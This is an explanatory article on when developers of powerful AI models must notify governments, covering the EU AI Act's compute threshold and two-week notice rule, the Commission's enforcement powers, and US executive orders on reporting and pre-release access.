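# Notifying governments about powerful AI models before release: the EU AI Act and US executive orders

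## What does it mean to notify a government about an AI model?

Notifying a government about an AI model means telling a public authority that the model exists, or soon will, and that it meets some condition in the authority's rules. The condition usually concerns how much computing went into the model or what the model can do. Private companies build the most capable models, so without notification, officials may first learn of one from its launch announcement, too late to test it or warn anyone it might put at risk before its release.

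The European Union legally requires notification under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. A provider (whoever develops a model and offers it in the EU) must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about its most powerful models within two weeks. The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

The United States has used executive orders, which are directives from the president to federal agencies. They rely on powers the president already holds, and a later president can revoke them. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to send the government regular reports. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His *Executive Order 14409* (2026) invites developers to show certain models to the government early but does not require them to.

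### Models, weights and training compute

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, from translation to writing software. The AI Act's term is "general-purpose AI model", and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* calls such models "the foundation for many different AI systems". A dangerous ability in the model can turn up in any product that companies make from it, which is a good reason to regulate the model as well as the products.

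Each set of rules marks out its own class of foundation models:

- The AI Act has the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a class for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to it once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Executive Order 14110 had the "dual-use foundation model", which could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.
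- Executive Order 14409 has the "covered frontier model". Its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems passes a threshold that the National Security Agency sets through classified tests.

The EU and American tests cover overlapping but different classes of models. A model could easily meet the EU's test, which starts from the amount of computing used, but not the American test of cyber capability.

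A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Executive Order 14110 defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". An enormous number of times, training software feeds text to the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The result is a file of billions of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

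Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet without getting a copy. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Much of the argument about notification depends on which option the developer chooses.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as one multiplication or one addition. Researchers dispute how well this total tracks danger, but it has a practical attraction for a regulator: a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The usual estimate is

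C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, weights) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of one.

The 6 is the number of operations for one parameter and one token, as counted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to correct the weights. It calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the intermediate values inside the network. Each of those calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses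 the same sum, 2 + 4 = 6.

For a small example, take a language model that the Commission uses to illustrate the method in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The result is roughly 130 times too small to trigger the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk.

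N counts active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. In a dense model every parameter is active, so N is the size of the model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) counts active rather than total parameters for such models. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate the compute twentyfold. The European Commission writes the formula with total parameters, but offers it only for some large dense models, where the two counts are equal.

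The formula is approximate because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. It is accurate only when the model is large compared with the length of text it reads at once. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The European Commission accepts any method, as long as the provider judges its estimate to be accurate within 30%.

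### Notifying, reporting, giving access and needing a licence

These four arrangements, which people often conflate, differ in what the developer hands over and, most importantly, in whether the government can stop a release.

A notification duty is the lightest of the duties. The developer tells an authority that a model meets, or will meet, the stated condition, but can go ahead without waiting for an answer, so the notice gives the authority no veto. The AI Act's two-week rule works this way. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 it has had separate powers to evaluate models and to request measures from providers, up to recalling a model from the market. A notice mainly helps the Commission know which models to examine.

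Under a reporting duty, a developer gives the authority specified information about its work, once or at intervals. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require this information "on an ongoing basis". Companies had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The reporting provisions did not require companies to get approval before release, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model the next day without breaching them, though it might have violated other laws.

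Pre-release access lets officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, examine major new models before and after release. Such access gives the government knowledge and a chance to persuade the developer, but no legal power to refuse the release.

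A licence differs from notification because the developer may not act until the government agrees, so either a refusal or a delayed decision stops the release. Neither the AI Act's notification rule nor either executive order creates a licence for releasing a model, and Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a scheme unless an existing statute authorised it or Congress passed a new one.

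The legal categories do not determine how much pressure a government can apply in practice. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and responded by disabling customer access to both models, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

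The government used export-control law to halt two models that summer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether those rules fit the case. The episode also affected how critics see the voluntary scheme. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "'voluntary' in name only". That charge is hard for outsiders to check because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear even which models the framework covers.

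### When a duty begins

A notification rule can apply at several stages of a model's development, and the earliest is planning. Once a developer has fixed the model's size and the amount of training data, it can calculate before training starts whether the run will pass a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 applied at this stage, since it required companies to report "ongoing or planned" training, and so does the AI Act. When the Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the European Commission expected notices within two weeks even from providers that were only planning to train a model with systemic risk.

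A duty to notify can also apply throughout training. This suits information that changes during training, such as the security of the computers or early test results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify "when developing" a model with systemic risk, so they should not wait until the model is finished.

A third possible trigger for notification is crossing a threshold. This covers developers whose plans change, such as those who decide to extend a training run or further train a model that had stayed below the threshold. The timing is clear for a compute threshold, because developers can track how much compute they use. It is harder to determine for a capability threshold, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed.

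Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets access to a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, which in the Congressional Research Service's example include critical infrastructure companies. This assumes a staged release, in which selected organisations get the model before its wider release so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

The latest point at which a duty to notify could begin is public release. The AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which covers first making a model available in the EU, free or for payment. A notification duty that began then would be of little use, because the authority would learn of the model at the same time as everybody else. The date still matters for other purposes. For example, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

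How much a late notice matters depends on who holds the model's weights. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because customers used them through a service the company controlled. A developer in that position can also add a filter or close the account of someone who misuses the model. If the weights had been public, the same government order could have stopped Anthropic from offering the models itself, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working, and nobody could have recalled them.

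Whoever holds a copy can also train away the developer's safeguards. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by defining dual-use foundation models to include those that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer supplied safeguards to users. A notice about an open-weight model is therefore useful almost entirely before publication, when the developer can still fix a problem, delay the release or keep the weights private. A later notice may help others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but nobody can undo the release.

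### The instruments by date

The table lists the main steps in order. It includes one document that imposed no duty, the 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency.

| Date | Instrument | What it did | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models | Not through the reporting duty |
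| July 2024 | NTIA report | Recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them | No, it was advice |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked Executive Order 14110 | No |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Required providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | Not through the notice, and the Commission could not yet enforce the duties |
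| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Called for a voluntary framework for government access to covered frontier models | No, and its text disclaims any licensing power |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act enforcement powers | Let the Commission demand information, evaluate models, request a recall and impose fines | Yes, through powers separate from the notice |

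## When must a provider notify the European Commission, and what must it send?

A provider must notify the Commission as soon as possible, and within two weeks at most, after learning that a model it intends for the EU market will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The notice can simply give the amount of compute and explain how the provider estimated it. This duty comes from Article 51 of the AI Act, which defines general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Article 52, which sets the procedure for notifying the Commission about them.

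### What the two articles require

Article 51(1)(a) of the Act places a model in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The standard is relative, so it rises whenever someone builds a more capable model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the standard is not a fixed level of ability.

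A provider would struggle to apply such a standard by itself, particularly to a model that does not exist yet. Article 51(2) provides a measurable test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may try to prove that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

Article 52(1) requires the provider of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) to notify the Commission. That condition concerns capabilities and does not mention compute. Read literally, the requirement would also cover a company that matched the world's best models with less than 10^25 FLOP. A plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 52* supports this reading by giving the trigger as "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", but the summary has no legal force.

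The European Commission takes a narrower view in its guidelines, tying the notice to a requirement that leads to the presumption. It says only two such requirements exist for now, which are passing 10^25 FLOP and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 112*, the explanatory paragraph that accompanies Article 52, supports this view because it also refers to "the requirements that lead to the presumption" (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In practice, compute determines whether the developer of a new model must notify the Commission. If a very capable model uses less compute, the Commission can still bring it into the class by its own decision.

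The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". Two weeks is the outer limit, so a company that has its figure ready on the first day should not wait until the fourteenth. Neither the article nor the guidelines specify how much delay within the two weeks is acceptable.

The two weeks start when the requirement is met or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second phrase means a forecast can start the two weeks, but the article does not specify who must know or how certain the forecast must be. According to the European Commission, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. That requires less certainty than "will be met" suggests, and a provider with uncertain plans could dispute it. However, a test based on what a provider can foresee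 prevents a company from postponing its duty by declining to do the calculation.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that follows a different reading risks enforcement action.

### Why the clock can start before training does

Recital 112 explains the early start by noting that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's copy). Providers can therefore know whether a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it.

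A company is unlikely to train a model that reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP without first working out how much computing the training will use, because it must commit so many chips and so much money. For one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, one chip performs about 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take around 2,300 chips running without a break. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Commission Q&A that predates the guidelines, puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

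Providers plan training and allocate chips before the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model acquires its general abilities. The European Commission therefore says that a provider should estimate the model's total training compute before starting that run. If the estimate passes the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate falls short, the provider should monitor its actual and expected use of compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

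Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. According to the recital, this matters most for planned open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the model is public. The AI Office also encourages informal cooperation during training, which is difficult if the provider has not yet contacted it.

### What counts towards the threshold

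The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, so a provider has to add up the compute from several activities. Recital 111 lists three of them: pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Because a complete list is impractical, the European Commission sets a general rule. Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines then classify the common cases.

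| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The large pre-training run | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
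| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the new model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded data can affect whether a provider must notify the Commission. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

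Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 6.5 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, the training run takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. To prepare the training data, the developer had a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of private text, and kept the best tenth. Writing text requires only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token:

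2 × (2 × 10^11) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer could exclude the nine trillion tokens it discarded, the total would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have to notify.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the new model's total. But if the developer uses the parent to generate private training data, the compute used to generate it does count, under the rule on synthetic data.

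The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, but using them does not reduce a developer's total.

Compute used after release also counts towards the threshold. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the life of the same model, even after the model goes on the market. A provider that released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later spent another 2.5 × 10^24 on improving it would pass the threshold, and would have to notify the Commission about a model already in use. Recital 111 does not clearly rule this out. It says the total "includes" work done "prior to deployment", which leaves room for later work to count too.

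### How accurate the estimate must be

The 30% margin applies to the figure the provider reports, and the provider uses its best judgement to decide whether the figure is that accurate. The European Commission allows this margin because some providers must make their estimate before training is complete, but it expects them to document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

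For most large models, the margin doesn't affect whether the provider must notify. If a provider reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure should be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25, which is entirely above the threshold. The margin matters for estimates between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where the true figure could be above or below the threshold. A provider that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify based on that estimate, but it has good reason to watch its compute closely.

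### What the notice contains and how to file it

Article 52(1) asks for the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a model that passes the compute threshold, the European Commission says this should cover in particular:

- the estimated compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

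The list does not include test results, a planned release date or a description of what the model can do. A provider needs to include evidence about capabilities only if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The AI Office therefore learns from the notice only that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is. It has to learn about the model's dangers through the provider's other duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, or by asking questions later.

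Providers must file notifications through EU SEND, a platform for sending confidential documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers also use it to report serious incidents and submit several other required documents. The Commission has also set up an email address for providers who need to notify it, and offers them practical guidance.

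A company outside the EU can file through its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for it under the Act. It must appoint one before placing the model on the market. The notice can fall due months earlier, so the company may have to notify the Commission before it must have a representative.

### A worked example

A company plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The run will take:

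6 × (4 × 10^11) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The company will train the model for 100 days from 1 March, using 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Total training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 28. The company intends to release the model in the EU on 1 September.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company fixes the plan, so it knows that the model will pass the threshold |
| **15 February** | **Last day to notify, counting from the plan** |
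| 1 March | Training begins |
| 28 March | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| **11 April** | **Last day to notify, for a company that learned of it only on 28 March** |
| 8 June | Training ends |
| 1 September | The company releases the model |

For this company the deadline is 15 February, two weeks before training starts. It could hardly rely on the April date, because its planned total is more than three times the threshold and would still be far above it if the estimate were off by 30%.

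A change of plan could produce a deadline in between. Suppose the company had first planned to use only 4 trillion tokens, which would have taken 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and decided on 20 March to continue to 15 trillion. It would know from that day that the model would pass the threshold, so its notice would be due by 3 April. The April deadline in the table applies only if the company did not know in advance and could not reasonably have foreseen that the model would pass the threshold. An unexpected need for more computing late in the run might qualify. A company that had forgotten to count its synthetic data would have a weaker excuse, because it could have worked out the correct total beforehand.

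The release date does not affect any of these deadlines. A notice sent on 15 February would reach the AI Office about six and a half months before the release, and one sent on 11 April nearly five months before. If the company postponed the launch until December, its notice would still be due in February.

A provider that launches a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify under the compute rule, however many people use the model. Release still matters because the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, so a company with no plans to do that may not have to notify the Commission.

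### Research before release

In February the model in the example is only a plan, and the Act appears not to cover work at that stage. Article 2(8), in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Two of the Act's definitions support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, which the company has not yet done.

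The European Commission responded to this objection in its questions and answers. It accepts the exclusion "as a general matter", but says that some duties concern the development of models intended for the market, including the duties to notify, to document training and to assess systemic risk. The article on systemic risk supports this view because it expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's development.

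The Commission's reading is more convincing. If the duty began only at release, most models would already have passed the threshold, and the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would apply only when a provider planned further training for a model already on the market. Recital 112 would also make no sense, since it says that the notice helps the AI Office to anticipate a release.

The Commission's argument, however, depends on the company's intentions. It concerns models "intended for" the market, and the Commission's guidelines refer to training a model "with a view to" placing it there. A laboratory that trains a very large model purely for research, with no plan to release it, therefore has a good case for not notifying the Commission. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the laboratory later decides to sell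 the model in the EU, the model will already have passed the threshold, and Article 52 does not specify exactly when the two-week notification period begins. Counting from the day of that decision would be safest.

### Models used only inside a company

A company might also keep a powerful model for its own staff. Under the Act's definitions, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity. That wording doesn't clearly cover a model that no outsider receives.

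Recital 97 extends the idea. As the European Commission explains it, a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then puts that system into service, which can include using the system itself. The recital makes an exception for internal use, but only if three conditions all hold:

- the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others
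- the use does not affect people's rights
- the model is not a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

A model above the compute threshold normally fails the last condition. If the company in the example gives its European engineers a programming assistant based on the model in mid-June, then on this reading the company places the model on the market in June, although customers will not see it until September. The February deadline stays the same. This reading matters more for a company that never plans to sell its model, because keeping the model in-house would not take it outside the Act.

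This conclusion is less certain than the one on research because it rests on a recital, which explains the law but cannot create a duty by itself. The later guidelines give internal use as an example of placing on the market only where that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The example does not repeat the point about systemic risk. The rule also has a geographic limit, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union". A company that used an unreleased model only in its California offices, and did not intend to offer it in Europe, would probably not have to notify the Commission.

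### Older models

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, so the deadline for an earlier model depends on how far the provider had progressed with it by then.

| Position on 2 August 2025 | Notice due |
|---|---|
| The model was already on the EU market | By 2 August 2027 |
| The provider had trained the model, was training it or was planning to, with a view to a later EU release | By 16 August 2025 |
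| The provider had not yet planned the model | Two weeks after it knows that the model will pass the threshold |

The European Commission says that the extra time for models already on the market covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle". It also takes a broad view of what counts as the same model, so a provider that released a model in June 2025 and improved it through 2026 could wait until August 2027 to notify. A new pre-training run would create a new model, which would not get the extra time. Companies often give successive models similar names, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which deadline applies.

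Providers that expected trouble meeting their duties on time were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies placing a model with systemic risk on the market for the first time. It still treated the duty to notify as binding during the first year, before its enforcement powers began. A provider that should have notified by 16 August 2025 and still had not a year later would have been in breach and could have been fined.

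### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament (2026) had adopted the text on 16 June. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The later deadlines do not postpone the duty to notify the Commission about a model, because high-risk systems are a separate category in the Act, covering AI for certain sensitive purposes.

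The Omnibus left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and neither article has a label. The threshold and the two-week limit also match the wording the Commission quoted in its guidelines a year earlier. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) is also unchanged, so the Omnibus did not resolve how that exclusion fits with early notification.

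## What can the Commission do once it has been notified?

The Commission can demand information from the provider, test the model, request changes to it and, in a serious case, request its removal from the market. It can also fine the provider. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but none of them requires the provider to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities automatically belongs to the systemic-risk class, whether or not the Commission uses any of these powers, and its provider takes on extra duties. Article 52 sets out how a provider can contest the classification and how the Commission can add other models to the class.

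### Contesting the classification

A provider may argue that its model meets the condition but exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Article 52(2) requires the arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out much weaker than others of its size. It could submit test results showing that the model has no dangerous capabilities beyond those of older, smaller models.

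The early deadline makes it hard for a company to substantiate an argument that its model does not present systemic risks. Article 52(2) provides for such arguments only "with its notification", and a company that notifies the Commission during planning has no model to test. It would have to predict what the model will be unable to do. The article does not mention later submissions, although nothing in it stops the Commission from considering one.

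If the provider's arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not suspend the provider's duties while it waits. A provider that delays its risk assessment until the Commission decides could therefore be in breach.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model, which means placing it in the class by decision. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under Article 51(1)(b), as reproduced in the unofficial copy *EU AI Act*, the model must have "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

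Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for judging this. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* mentions the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the model's modalities (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images). The European Commission also gives the number of users, scalability, access to tools and evaluations of the model's capabilities as examples. The criteria cover impact as well as ability, so the Commission could designate a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP if enough people relied on it. It can update the criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

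Article 52(1) also covers providers that fail to notify. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not reported, it may designate that model as having systemic risk.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. One reason might be that newer models have overtaken the provider's model, since the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation, the provider can apply again six months after that decision.

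This procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. Article 52 contains no equivalent for a model that entered the class by passing the compute threshold, even if the provider's original arguments failed for lack of evidence and the provider now has that evidence.

### The list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no deadline for the first list. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one or said how many notifications it has received. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular model is classified as having systemic risk or whether its provider notified the Commission on time.

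TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. This is the nearest public figure to a count of notified models, but it is a number of companies, and she did not say how many of them had sent a notice.

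### The duties that come with the class

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
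- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The risks in question are large-scale harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission's list includes cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of control over AI, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

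Article 55 does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or what a risk assessment should contain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers" whose models are classed as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to send the AI Office two main documents.

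The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them. The Model Report, written for each model, gives the results of the assessment and the company's reasons for going ahead. The table applies the Code's deadlines to the company in the previous section, which notified the Commission on 15 February and planned to release its model on 1 September.

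| Document | Deadline in the Code | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company must adopt it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 15 March |
| Copy of the Framework for the AI Office | Within five business days of adoption | About 22 March |
| Model Report | By the time the company places the model on the market | 1 September |
| Model Report, if the company has sent an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith | Up to 15 business days later | About 22 September |

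The AI Office would know the company's general approach more than five months before the release. The evidence about this model could arrive on launch day, or the full version could arrive three weeks later. Officials who want test results sooner have to ask for them.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed any part of the Code.

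Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it can choose another way of showing that it does. The Code's deadlines do not bind it, so the AI Office may have to request documents that signatories send without being asked. Signing could also reduce a company's fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

### Release without approval

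A company can release a model once it has met its own duties, whether or not the AI Office has finished reading the documents.

Virkkunen said in October 2026 that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). To stop a company that disagreed, the Commission would have to use its enforcement powers, and it is unclear how early it could do so. The Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not expressly allow it to block a first release.

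### The powers since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss risk assessment and safeguards with providers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice". They began during the first year, before the Commission could enforce the rules. If the dialogues are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers.

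The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

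The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* of the Act allows this for two purposes. The first is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it supplied is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, which is limited to models in the systemic-risk class but doesn't require officials to find the provider's information insufficient first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other means.

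Depending on what it finds, the Commission may request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the duties of all providers and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

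The last is the most drastic, but the article does not require an evaluation first. The Commission need only consider it "necessary and appropriate", a standard that leaves plenty of room for a legal challenge. A provider can sometimes avoid such measures by offering commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

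To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear from it before deciding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Fines for failing to notify

The Commission can probably fine a provider just for failing to notify it. Article 101 does not mention notification, but it covers a provider that has "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", without listing those provisions.

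The duty to notify is in Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy, shows that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the whole chapter. Notification is one of the chapter's main duties, so the "relevant provisions" in the article on fining these providers probably include it. The Commission also gives notification as its first example of what providers had to do during the year before enforcement began.

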